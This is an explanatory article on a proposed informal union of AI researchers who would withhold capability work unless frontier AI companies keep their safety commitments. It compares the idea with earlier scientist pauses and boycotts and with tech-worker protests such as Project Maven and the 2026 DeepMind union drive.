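# An informal union of AI researchers: making work conditional on safety commitments

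## What the proposal is and who has made it

An informal union of AI researchers is a proposed agreement among people who build advanced AI systems to withhold some of their work unless their employer meets safety conditions. They would not need to form a legal trade union. The idea has circulated since about 2023 in online discussions of AI risk. It came closer to practice in 2026, when staff at Google DeepMind in London began seeking formal union recognition, mainly over military contracts, and two writers published outlines of agreements that AI researchers could sign.

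The employers concerned are mostly frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One of the 2026 outlines lists seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The work at issue is mostly capability research, which is meant to make AI models more able rather than safer, though some research, such as the study of what goes on inside a model, can do both. Many of these companies also publish a safety framework, a set of rules that the company writes and can change, covering which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

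### One researcher's problem

A safety promise can help a company recruit, and the company can later drop it with very little consequence. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the writer Garrison Lovely gives the example of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. DeepMind's founders turned down a Facebook bid that would have paid them about twice as much, after Mark Zuckerberg refused a clause putting the technology under an independent ethics board. Google accepted such a clause, and another ruling out military use. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. In early 2025 Google removed a section of its AI policy that ruled out applications "likely to cause harm", and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use".

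A researcher who joined DeepMind partly because of those clauses can object internally or threaten to quit. But managers who have just dropped a public promise presumably expected some unhappiness, and one departure adds little to it. If she threatens to quit and then stays, nobody has much reason to believe her next time. If she does quit, she loses whatever say she had, and usually a lot of money. Much of a researcher's pay comes as unvested equity, which is promised company shares that the employee loses by leaving before a set date. Someone whose shares vest in equal parts over four years, and who resigns after one, loses three quarters of them.

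Lone resignations sometimes achieve something. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had supported the union effort at DeepMind, left because she believed the company's military contracts lacked proper human oversight. She also made public the terms of her employment agreement, which barred her for life from disparaging DeepMind. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company is now looking to amend that clause in existing contracts. That is a real concession, but it concerns what staff may say about DeepMind, not the military work that led Liguori to leave.

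A joint commitment changes the incentives for both management and researchers. Suppose that two hundred colleagues sign one text, each promising to stop work on the next model if the company abandons a named safety test. Management then has to weigh the loss of their work before it decides whether to abandon the test. Each signatory can make her promise conditional on enough others making it, so she never has to act alone. The shared wording matters about as much as the number of signatories, because if two hundred people privately set slightly different conditions, those conditions would be met at different times and management could deal with each person separately.

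Each of these promises is a conditional refusal, which is a commitment to withhold specified work if a stated condition does not hold. The trigger is the event or finding that obliges the signatories to act. The designers hope the company will keep the test rather than lose the work, so that the trigger never occurs. That depends on management believing the signatories, and management may doubt that someone with a few million dollars of unvested equity would follow through.

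### What members take on

WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reported that in July 2026, employees of some of the largest AI companies called on the US government to take a more cautious approach, with support from vice presidents at Meta and Google. Signing an open letter does not commit anyone to further action. The signatories could keep training models without breaking their word, which may be part of why vice presidents felt able to sign.

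Someone who signs a conditional pledge promises to do or stop doing something once a specified condition is met. Somebody trustworthy has to hold and count the names, but a pledge doesn't need dues, meetings or officers.

An informal union is a group that coordinates conditional refusals without being a legally recognised trade union. Its members have the same central obligation as people who sign a pledge, along with looser obligations to settle the conditions together, protect each other's names, and perhaps support colleagues who lose pay. In return, they get a group that can talk to management, press it over an evasive answer, and revise the conditions as the technology changes. The employer has no legal duty to bargain with the group.

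An employer does have that duty towards a recognised trade union. Members pay dues and would normally join a strike they voted for, but membership alone doesn't oblige anyone to refuse unsafe work. The DeepMind case shows both the appeal of this route and its main limit. In May 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, wrote to Google asking for recognition. Fortune (2026) noted that no vote had yet taken place among employees generally, although headlines said DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. Google declined to recognise the unions for bargaining on "pay, hours and holiday" and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

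The staff thought the talks went badly. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to trigger a ballot that would bind the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By 1 December Steinhorn was reporting that a vote was near in the office of 1,200 people. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. They say management's legal position is that a union may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but has no say in which contracts or technologies people work on. If management is right, a recognised union could not negotiate the right the organisers want. An informal union can raise any subject, but it has to give the company a reason to listen.

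The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees in the US formed in 2021, falls in between. Google's parent company doesn't recognise it for collective bargaining, but the union has negotiated agreements on behalf of Google contractors, according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*.

### What researchers could withhold

The possible actions differ a great deal in what they cost the person taking them. Roughly from cheapest to dearest:

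1. Declining a task. The researcher turns down one project and carries on with the rest of the job. This is what the DeepMind organisers want as a right for each employee.
2. Doing only safety work. The researcher still comes in every day but does no capability research at all. Managers may tolerate this for a week and call it a breach of contract after a month.
3. Taking leave. Holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave stops the work without anyone breaking a rule, provided that management grants it.
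4. Striking. Employees stop work together to press a demand, intending to come back.
5. Resigning. The researcher gives up the salary, the unvested equity and any further part in internal decisions.

The order won't be the same for everyone. A researcher whose visa depends on their employer could lose more from a strike that ends in dismissal than from a well-timed resignation with another job lined up.

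DeepMind staff have also talked about "research strikes". Lovely, drawing on the Guardian's reporting, describes these as holding back work likely to improve core products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, while still producing minor updates so that nobody notices. Secrecy protects the people involved but makes bargaining harder, because managers who can't tell a research strike from a slow quarter have no reason to make concessions to end it. Announcing a refusal puts participants at more risk but makes it much clearer what the company has to do.

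### Where the idea came from

Two early versions appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. *Unions for AI safety?* proposed a union spanning several AI companies, which could demand a pause or slower development and back the demand with work slowdowns or strikes at all of them at once. Unions in other fiercely competitive industries already bargain with many employers together. The post also raised the difficulty that well-paid AI staff may not feel they need a union, though their pay would let them fund one generously.

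Commenters doubted that AI staff want more caution than their bosses do, and one recalled reports of people leaving Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too slow. The poster replied that what matters is whether a company behaves more cautiously when its management must bargain with a union, rather than whether staff are more cautious than their bosses. But if the members mostly want bigger stock awards and faster launches, bargaining with them adds no caution. Another commenter pointed out that unions have a good record on dangers to their own members but a much weaker one on harms to outsiders, such as pollution. A group that recruits people specifically because they accept certain safety conditions avoids much of this trouble, but it is smaller.

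A commenter on the Forum's other early post, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, suggested a group called "Machine Learning Workers for Responsible AI". The model was the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which scientists from the American atomic bomb project founded after the Second World War. The group would organise around AI safety alone, across companies and countries. Unlike an American union, it would not need to win a majority at any one employer. Its members would lack a union's legal protection, but the commenter hoped that public scrutiny would deter companies from firing them. The suggestion closely resembles the informal union, except that it does not state any obligation to stop work.

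The two outlines from 2026 supply that obligation in different ways. One is a walkout pledge, in which each researcher would promise to stop capability research for some number of months if enough peers across the frontier companies promised the same. Researchers could keep the pledge by taking leave, walking out, or coming in and doing only safety work. It was inspired by biologists who recently decided to halt their own work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. The other outline is a resignation agreement, in which staff would promise to quit if their employer crossed agreed red lines. A third party would keep the names confidential, tell the employer how many people had signed, and perhaps rule on whether the company had crossed a line.

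The walkout pledge takes effect when it reaches a set number of signatures, so no company can prevent the stoppage by behaving better. It is closer to a protest aimed at governments and the public, though it would also bring some months of delay. Under the resignation agreement, a company can avoid resignations by staying within the agreed lines, which gives it a reason to keep its promises but also to look for loopholes in the wording. The resignation agreement has the better structure for changing what an employer does. Its weakness is that it goes straight to the action on the list that is hardest for signers to take, and people will hesitate to sign that for anything short of an emergency. A designer could keep its conditions and attach a refusal that is easier to carry out.

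In November 2026 the idea reached a wider audience when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called on AI company employees to unionise. Alexander supports a global pause in AI development but has argued against a campaign of "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in a hostile reply, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. *Can "Superintelligence" Researcher Unions Decentralize AI Power?* (Steinhorn 2026) summarises Alexander's point that the usual objection to stopping alone, "our competitor will do it instead", carries less weight once the competitor's staff are refusing too. Steinhorn adds that researchers would have to care enough to stop building something, and that not all of them do.

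The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is part of the same history. Its name doesn't show which of the forms above it takes, so a researcher thinking of joining should ask what members have promised to do, what would trigger that promise, and who decides that the trigger has occurred.

### What a designer has to settle

The first thing to assess is how much power researchers have, because if a company can replace them quickly, no wording of their conditions will help them. A venture capitalist writing for Brookings argues that technical staff at the leading companies may have more power than chief executives. Lovely largely agrees about the present but expects researchers to lose that leverage once AI systems can do AI research themselves.

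The designer next has to ask who would join, and who among them would keep the promise when doing so became hard. The answer limits which conditions the group can set. A demand that only the most worried tenth of the staff accept will produce a small group that management can do without. This is the case for starting with low-bar conditions, which are modest enough that most researchers would accept them and a responsible employer could easily meet them. The text, with its trigger, minimum number of signatories and procedure for deciding disputes, is worth drafting only after the conditions are chosen. A lawyer can then examine the draft, and may well send the designer back to change who can sign or what they can promise to withhold.

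## What earlier refusals by scientists achieved

Scientists from different institutions have agreed several times to refuse a kind of work. The work stopped for a while when the signatories were the people who would otherwise have done it and few others could. When others were able and willing to take over, it continued, although the refusal sometimes changed the public debate. Six well-known cases, from 1957 to 2024, probably make joint refusal look more effective than it usually is, because an agreement that fell apart after a month would have left few traces.

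### Pauses by the people doing the work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. By the summer of 1973 a group including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had given the gut bacterium *E. coli* new genes for antibiotic resistance. Some colleagues worried that a modified strain could escape and spread disease, and the president of the US National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, for advice.

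Berg answered in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its eleven signers asked scientists everywhere to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For work with animal DNA in general, they asked only for care. The deferral would last until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The signers also asked for an international meeting early the next year.

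The signatories were giving up work of their own. Cohen and Boyer signed, as did James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA. Berg had already shelved some experiments with DNA from a tumour virus after a colleague warned of the risk to laboratory staff.

*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that many scientists objected to the letter but everyone observed the pause. Berg is not a neutral source, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Despite some loud dissent, they decided the work could resume under strict rules.

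The pause had lasted seven months by then. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates its end to 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines. NIH set a level of containment for each type of experiment. The most secure laboratories had airlocks and showers, and some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside. NIH also prohibited some lines of research, then relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated.

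The letter almost certainly caused the delay, because several groups were already planning the experiments and no law prevented them. The pause is harder to credit with preventing harm, since the feared hazards never appeared in hundreds of millions of later experiments. The lasting result was a set of rules that scientists had largely written themselves. Congress considered laws in the 1970s but passed none, although a few states and cities adopted their own rules. Berg thinks the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work. He may be right, but NIH also funded the vast majority of this research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

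The bird flu pause of 2012 began under more pressure. Two research teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread between ferrets through the air, and their papers caused an outcry. In January 2012, flu researchers from around the world announced a 60-day pause. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (2013) describes the pause as covering any research on highly pathogenic H5N1 that would produce viruses more transmissible in mammals. The 40 signatories included the leaders of both teams, Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka.

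The influenza researchers wanted time to explain the benefits and safety of their work, and to let governments and funders review their policies. This took longer than planned, and the 60-day pause lasted a year, as Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* reported. Some researchers lost patience sooner. Three leading ones called for an end to the pause while it was still in effect, in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012).

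In January 2013 the group declared that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others" (quoted in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*). All 40 signed the letter restarting the work. According to BioWorld's *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium*, they attached the condition that nobody should restart in a country that had not yet decided on the terms for such research.

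The forty researchers set their own aims and judged for themselves whether they had met them, at a time when they wanted to get back to work. The aims concerned discussion and review, so nobody had to show that the experiments were safe enough. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* reports that an editorial in Nature at the time regarded the balance of risk and benefit as unsettled.

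The pause stopped experiments that these laboratories wanted to run, but not publication of the ferret studies, which came out in June 2012, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. When the pause ended, Collins and Fauci, who ran NIH and its infectious disease institute, praised the researchers for allowing time to think. Funders might well have imposed some delay anyway, given the outcry, so the pledge itself probably caused somewhat less than a year of delay and gave governments a chance to write rules in that time.

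The most recent case is the agreement on mirror life that inspired the walkout pledge. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could let it spread unchecked. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Two of the 38 were Nobel laureates, and some had been working towards a mirror cell. The group asked funders not to support such work, but did not oppose research on mirror-image molecules for medicines.

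The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. No laboratory could have broken the agreement yet, so two years of compliance is weak evidence that it can hold. The agreement did lead some researchers to drop a project they had found exciting, before anybody had built a company or a career on finishing it.

### Refusals that others could work around

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Two years later, academics at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge against it. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" (reprinted in Thomsen 2018, *The Strategic Defense Initiative*). They argued that a reliable shield was technically impossible, that a partial one would speed up the arms race, and that researchers who took the money would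 lend the programme respectability. They set no condition for ending the refusal.

It did extremely well as a petition. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) counted more than 40 participating campuses that October, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. By May 1986 there were 6,500 signatories, including 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. More than 500 British scientists made a similar promise, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*.

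The signatories also seem to have represented their profession fairly well. In a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, opponents of SDI outnumbered supporters by nearly two to one (Physics Today, 1986). Around 90 scientists backed a statement in favour of the programme (*APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*, Physics Today, 1986).

None of this left the programme short of researchers. The SDI office told the Los Angeles Times in early 1986 that it had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals, about ten times as many as it could fund. On those figures, nine out of ten applicants would have had to withdraw before any grant went unused. The pledge may have lowered the quality of the applicants, but the office's chief scientist, who had an interest in playing down its effect, said that most signatories worked in fields the programme didn't need. One of the organisers also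 conceded that plenty of people were willing to do the work. Much of it took place in government laboratories and industry, where few signatories worked.

The organisers also wanted to persuade Congress and the public. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that anyone who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. Congress regularly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, but its members were also worried about the cost and the arms control treaties, and nobody can say how much the pledge added. The programme continued until 1993, when a new administration renamed it and cut back its goals after the collapse of the Soviet Union.

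In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military projects, resigned from the SDI office's advisory panel on computing. He published short essays arguing that nobody could ever trust the software, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war. The panel carried on without him and reported that the software was feasible if the designers made the system less centralised. Withdrawing his labour achieved little, but his essays gave critics a detailed technical argument from somebody the programme itself had chosen as an expert.

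The physicists who signed the Göttingen declaration of 1957 had even less labour to withdraw. The West German government was considering nuclear weapons for its new army, and 14 physicists, most of them government advisers, wrote privately to the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, in November 1956. After meeting him, they agreed to keep their worries out of the press for the time being. In April 1957 the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as "nothing more than the development of the artillery" (quoted in Kuoppamäki 2007, *50 Years of Anti-Nuke*).

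A week later, 18 physicists and chemists went public, including four Nobel laureates, among them Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of nuclear fission. According to the English version on the University of Göttingen's page *The Manifesto*, they urged West Germany to do without nuclear weapons of any kind and said that none of them would help make, test or use such weapons. They gave no date or condition for ending the refusal. They also said they wanted to keep developing peaceful nuclear energy.

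The government took the declaration seriously. Within days, Adenauer, Strauss and two generals met five of the signatories for several hours, and Adenauer told the president that evening that the matter seemed settled to both sides' satisfaction. The historian Horst Kant describes in *Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* how the group then lost momentum. Most of them thought it wrong to speak out before the September election because they feared appearing to side with the opposition. In May 1958 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had drafted most of the text, published an article that several of the others read as a retreat. Some, such as Karl Wirtz, felt their role in civilian nuclear research required them to stay neutral. By the end of that year they had more or less stopped acting as a group.

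Adenauer won the election with an absolute majority. In March 1958, parliament approved nuclear-capable systems for the army, with the warheads in American custody (Schrafstetter, 2004, *The Long Shadow of the Past*). Strauss went to Washington the next month to order the first launchers. The army didn't need the eighteen scientists' help because it was buying American equipment.

West Germany never built a bomb, but the declaration probably wasn't the reason. The government had already renounced making nuclear weapons on its own soil in 1954. France secretly offered in 1957 to develop warheads jointly, which would have been a way around that promise, and German physicists might have been useful to that work. Krieger (1995), in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, instead credits the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union with closing off the German option through the Non-Proliferation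 Treaty of 1968.

The declaration mainly affected public debate. It helped to start a protest movement, and *Protest of the physicists* (Lorenz, 2011) finds that it forced the government to respond. The paper also finds that moral responsibility was only one of the signatories' motives and that the episode greatly helped their careers. Until 1955 the Allies had restricted nuclear research in Germany, and physicists who wanted reactors had an interest in showing that they didn't want bombs. They therefore gave up little by refusing, though this doesn't make the refusal insincere.

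### A boycott that ended in an assurance

In early 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, opened a joint centre with the defence arm of the conglomerate Hanwha. Local news outlets reported that the centre would produce software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. In April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from universities around the world announced a boycott. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales.

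The researchers said they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". He did so almost at once, and the dispute was over within days. Walsh was broadly satisfied but still had "a few question marks" (Meyer, 2018, *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*).

This is the only one of the six cases in which outsiders made a demand of an institution and got what they asked for. The condition helped a great deal because it named one person who could end the boycott with one statement that was easy for him to make. He said that KAIST had no intention of building such weapons in the first place. If that was true, the boycott produced a public promise without changing any research. If the news reports were accurate, the boycott may have changed the centre's plans,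 but the researchers had not asked for an inspection that would show whether it did. The assurance also left KAIST free to work on weapons that keep a human in control.

The signatories also risked little. They were withholding joint projects with a university other than their own, and none of them stood to lose a salary. An AI company employee who refuses work could lose theirs.

### How AI research compares

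Five features help to explain why some of these agreements held and what they achieved. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Case | Size of field | Commercial stakes | Clarity of the banned act | Ease of detection | Stated end condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen, 1957 | Small | Low for weapons, higher for reactors | Clear | Fairly easy, as a bomb project is large | None |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Small | Low at the time | Clear: two listed types of experiment | Moderate | Better evaluation or containment |
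| SDI, 1985 | Large | High for contractors | Clear: taking SDI money | Easy, through grant records | None |
| H5N1, 2012 | Very small | Low | Fairly clear | Moderate, as few laboratories could do it | 60 days, later the group's own judgement |
| KAIST, 2018 | Large, but one target | Low for signatories | Clear for collaborations, vague for weapons | Easy for collaborations, hard for weapons | An assurance from the president |
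| Mirror life, 2024 | Small | Low so far | Clear | Moderate | Compelling evidence of safety |
| Frontier AI | Medium to large | Very high | Depends on the wording | Easy for colleagues, hard for outsiders | Depends on the wording |

The size of the field seems to matter most, because it largely determines whether somebody else will do the work. The SDI pledge made a clear, easily checked promise, but it still did not deprive the programme of researchers. There are too few cases, though, to separate the effect of size from that of money, because there was also little to sell in the small fields.

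AI falls somewhere between the earlier cases in size. Thousands of people work at the frontier companies, far more than the forty or so scientists who could pause H5N1 research among themselves. But far fewer can design and run the largest training projects, and a refusal by a good share of them would do more damage than the SDI pledge did. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes AI researchers' early successes to a shared culture and a shortage of people with their skills. This is encouraging for an informal union, as long as both conditions last.

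The financial obstacles to stopping work look much greater in AI than in the cases where scientists did stop. The Asilomar scientists noted in their published conclusions that the new techniques had no practical application yet (*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1975). They lost some papers and perhaps a discovery to a seven-month delay. A frontier AI company that stopped for as long could lose its customers to a rival, and its researchers hold shares that would fall in value. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach would work as well on disputes involving economic self-interest.

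The designer of a pledge has more control over its clarity. A promise to stop "capability research" would cause arguments about which experiments count. Berg's group faced a similar problem with a new field of biology and solved it by naming two types of experiment that any competent biologist could recognise. An AI pledge could likewise name one training run, or the release of one model before a particular test.

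Breaches are harder to detect in AI because companies are secretive. Biologists in the 1970s published their results and applied to public funders, so a breach would probably have come to light. Colleagues within an AI company can usually see who is working on what, but a signatory at OpenAI can't see this at Google DeepMind and may suspect that people there are quietly continuing the work. An agreement covering several companies would need someone whom members at every company trust to report honestly.

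Scientists who refuse work lose nothing by stating what would end the refusal, and they weaken it by leaving this out. The Göttingen and SDI signatories gave their governments no way to bring them back short of abandoning the whole policy. KAIST's president, by contrast, could end the boycott in an afternoon. A good condition for an AI company would be nearly as easy to meet but harder to fake, such as publishing the result of a named test after an outside expert has checked it. The H5N1 case suggests that someone other than the signatories should decide when the company has met the condition.

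The most serious difference may be that the biologists who paused had their main funder on their side, and after 1976 that funder could cut off anyone who broke the rules. AI researchers at a company would be refusing the organisation that pays them, and it could break their agreement by offering a raise to whoever goes back to work first.

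## What refusals and resignation threats by technology staff achieved

Technology workers who refuse their own employer can lose their salaries, whereas most of the scientists who signed pledges and pauses kept theirs. The workers can also do their employer more damage. Since 2016 they have got quick results when management had little to lose by giving way, or when holding out would have left management with no company to run. Several of those gains did not last. Times in the table are counted from the first public demand.

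| Action | Demand | Participants | Time to a result | Cost to participants | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never Again pledge, 2016 | No databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin | More than 2,800 | Company statements within days | None | Never tested |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel a drone contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signers | 58 days | About a dozen resigned | Contract ended in 2019, weapons promise in 2025 |
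| OpenAI, 2023 | Replace the board and bring back the chief executive | More than 700 of about 770 staff | About 2 days | None | Chief executive still in place in 2026 |
| Google sit-ins, 2024 | Drop a cloud contract with Israel | Dozens | No concession | About 50 dismissed | Nothing |
| Google letters, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | About 1,000 signers | No concession | A few resigned | Nothing |
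| DeepMind union, 2026 | Ethical limits and a right to refuse projects | Union members in an office of 1,200 | No recognition after seven months | Low so far | Undecided |

### A promise nobody had to keep

During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump said he would consider a register of Muslims in the United States. On 13 December that year, the day before he met technology executives in New York, a group of technology workers published the Never Again pledge. The name refers to the Holocaust, and the text describes how IBM's machines helped the Nazis to organise it. Signers refused to help build databases that the US government could use to target people by race, religion or national origin. If they found such misuse at work, they would first try to correct it, then speak out. If their employer forced them to take part, they would resign "rather than comply".

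The pledge was a conditional refusal, because it named the work, the trigger and what signers would do. Within days Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook had said they would not help to build a Muslim register. Reporters had been pressing them for an answer since the start of the month, so their answers can't be credited to the pledge alone. The companies also gave up nothing by refusing, since the government hadn't asked them for a register. It never publicly asked for one, and no signer had to resign.

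The clause on national origin was harder to apply. A signer and a colleague could disagree about whether it covered software for immigration enforcement, and the pledge had no adjudicator with the authority to decide whether the trigger had occurred. The question is still relevant at Google, which sells cloud services to immigration agencies and ignored a large staff petition about those sales, according to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026).

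### Project Maven and what became of it

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google joined it in 2017 without telling most of its staff. According to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it in an internal blog post. Many engineers came to fear that the military would use the software to pick out people to kill. They wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology.

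The letter became public on 4 April 2018. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms.

The staff won less than they asked for. Google finished the contract, and the principles expressly left it free to do other work for the military. The concession also cost Google fairly little. Managers had told staff that Maven was worth about $9 million, although internal emails that reporters later obtained showed hopes of up to $250 million a year. Either sum was small for Google, and the publicity was making it harder for the company to recruit the people it wanted.

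Bloomberg reported that, at around the same time, nine engineers in Google's cloud business declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from all others. Google needed it to compete for classified work. The feature wasn't especially hard to build, and managers could have given the job to someone else, but they postponed it. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It cited its new principles and also admitted that it lacked some of the required certifications, which may be partly because it hadn't built the air gap.

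These nine people are the closest precedent for an informal union. They withheld one specified task, stayed in their jobs and seem to have suffered little for it. The timing probably helped them, since managers already facing the Maven dispute had good reason to avoid a second one. The delay lasted a few years, and Google now sells an air-gapped cloud that the US government has cleared for top secret data.

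The other gains did not last either. Palantir took over Maven, as Lovely notes, and the military has reportedly used it for targeting in the war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google set up an AI ethics team after the dispute and later fired its leaders, as The Next Web reports. Google dropped its promise not to build weapons after six years and eight months.

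When Google withdrew that promise in February 2025, no agreement obliged anyone to respond. The 4,000 people who signed in 2018 had asked for a policy, got most of it and gone back to work, and many had since left. A standing pledge to stop certain work if Google ever dropped the policy would have required no sacrifice from them in 2018, when the company was keen to settle, and it might have made managers hesitate seven years later.

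### Dismissals and unanswered letters

Google became much less tolerant of protest after Maven. In late 2019 it dismissed four staff activists, saying they had broken data security rules. It also made organising harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

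In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of the cloud business. They wanted Google to drop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shared with Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine employees that evening. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in total within a week or so. Some of those dismissed said they had only been standing nearby, while Google said each had personally disrupted work.

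The protesters had chosen about the weakest position they could. Occupying an office breaks ordinary rules of conduct, so Google could present the dismissals as punishment for misconduct rather than for opinions. There were also too few protesters for the company to miss their work. Declining a task, as the nine engineers had done, would have been harder to punish and no less effective. The dismissals presumably also deterred people who had nothing to do with the sit-ins, making it harder for later organisers to recruit them.

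Early in 2026 staff went back to writing letters. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed one opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. In April hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to turn down all classified military work. About 20 directors and vice presidents openly signed that letter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

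Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had tried a more targeted approach. He thought a few people who are very hard to replace drive most of the progress in AI, so Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might if ten of those few did, or even one. He chose to focus on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots.

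Turner worked around the missing mailing lists by posting about the Pentagon's demands in a DeepMind discussion channel, then writing privately to the more than 125 colleagues who reacted with a heart. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to act. Turner also sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms.

Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, the one frontier company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, but Turner doesn't think Dean used his position to stop Google's own deal. Turner resigned after Google signed. Dean also left that summer, too late to use his departure as leverage over the deal. Pichai tried to keep him, and Dean has given no public sign that the deal was why he left. Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal may well be right, but as far as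 anyone outside knows, Dean never told Pichai that he would leave if Google signed.

### The DeepMind union drive

The staff who sought a union at DeepMind in London went further than the letter writers, because they were building an organisation that could repeat its demands. They want Google to end the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries, restore the promise it dropped in 2025, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google would lose a great deal by meeting the first demand but very little by meeting the last, unless many people refused at once.

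Support for the bid is hard to measure. In the vote before the request in May, 98% backed it, but only members of the Communication Workers Union took part, according to Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Union members tend to want their union recognised.

Their letter gave Google 10 working days to reply. Management refused recognition on 19 May, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Management's offer of mediated talks started a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). Without an extension, that period would have ended in mid-June, nearly five months before the unions applied for a binding ballot.

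By December the staff still had no recognised union, and the organisers hoped more than half of the office would vote. Steinhorn reports that management had first argued that unions were undemocratic, then turned to its narrow reading of what a union may negotiate. Google has let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, attributes this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces, so the decision probably doesn't mean the company has softened.

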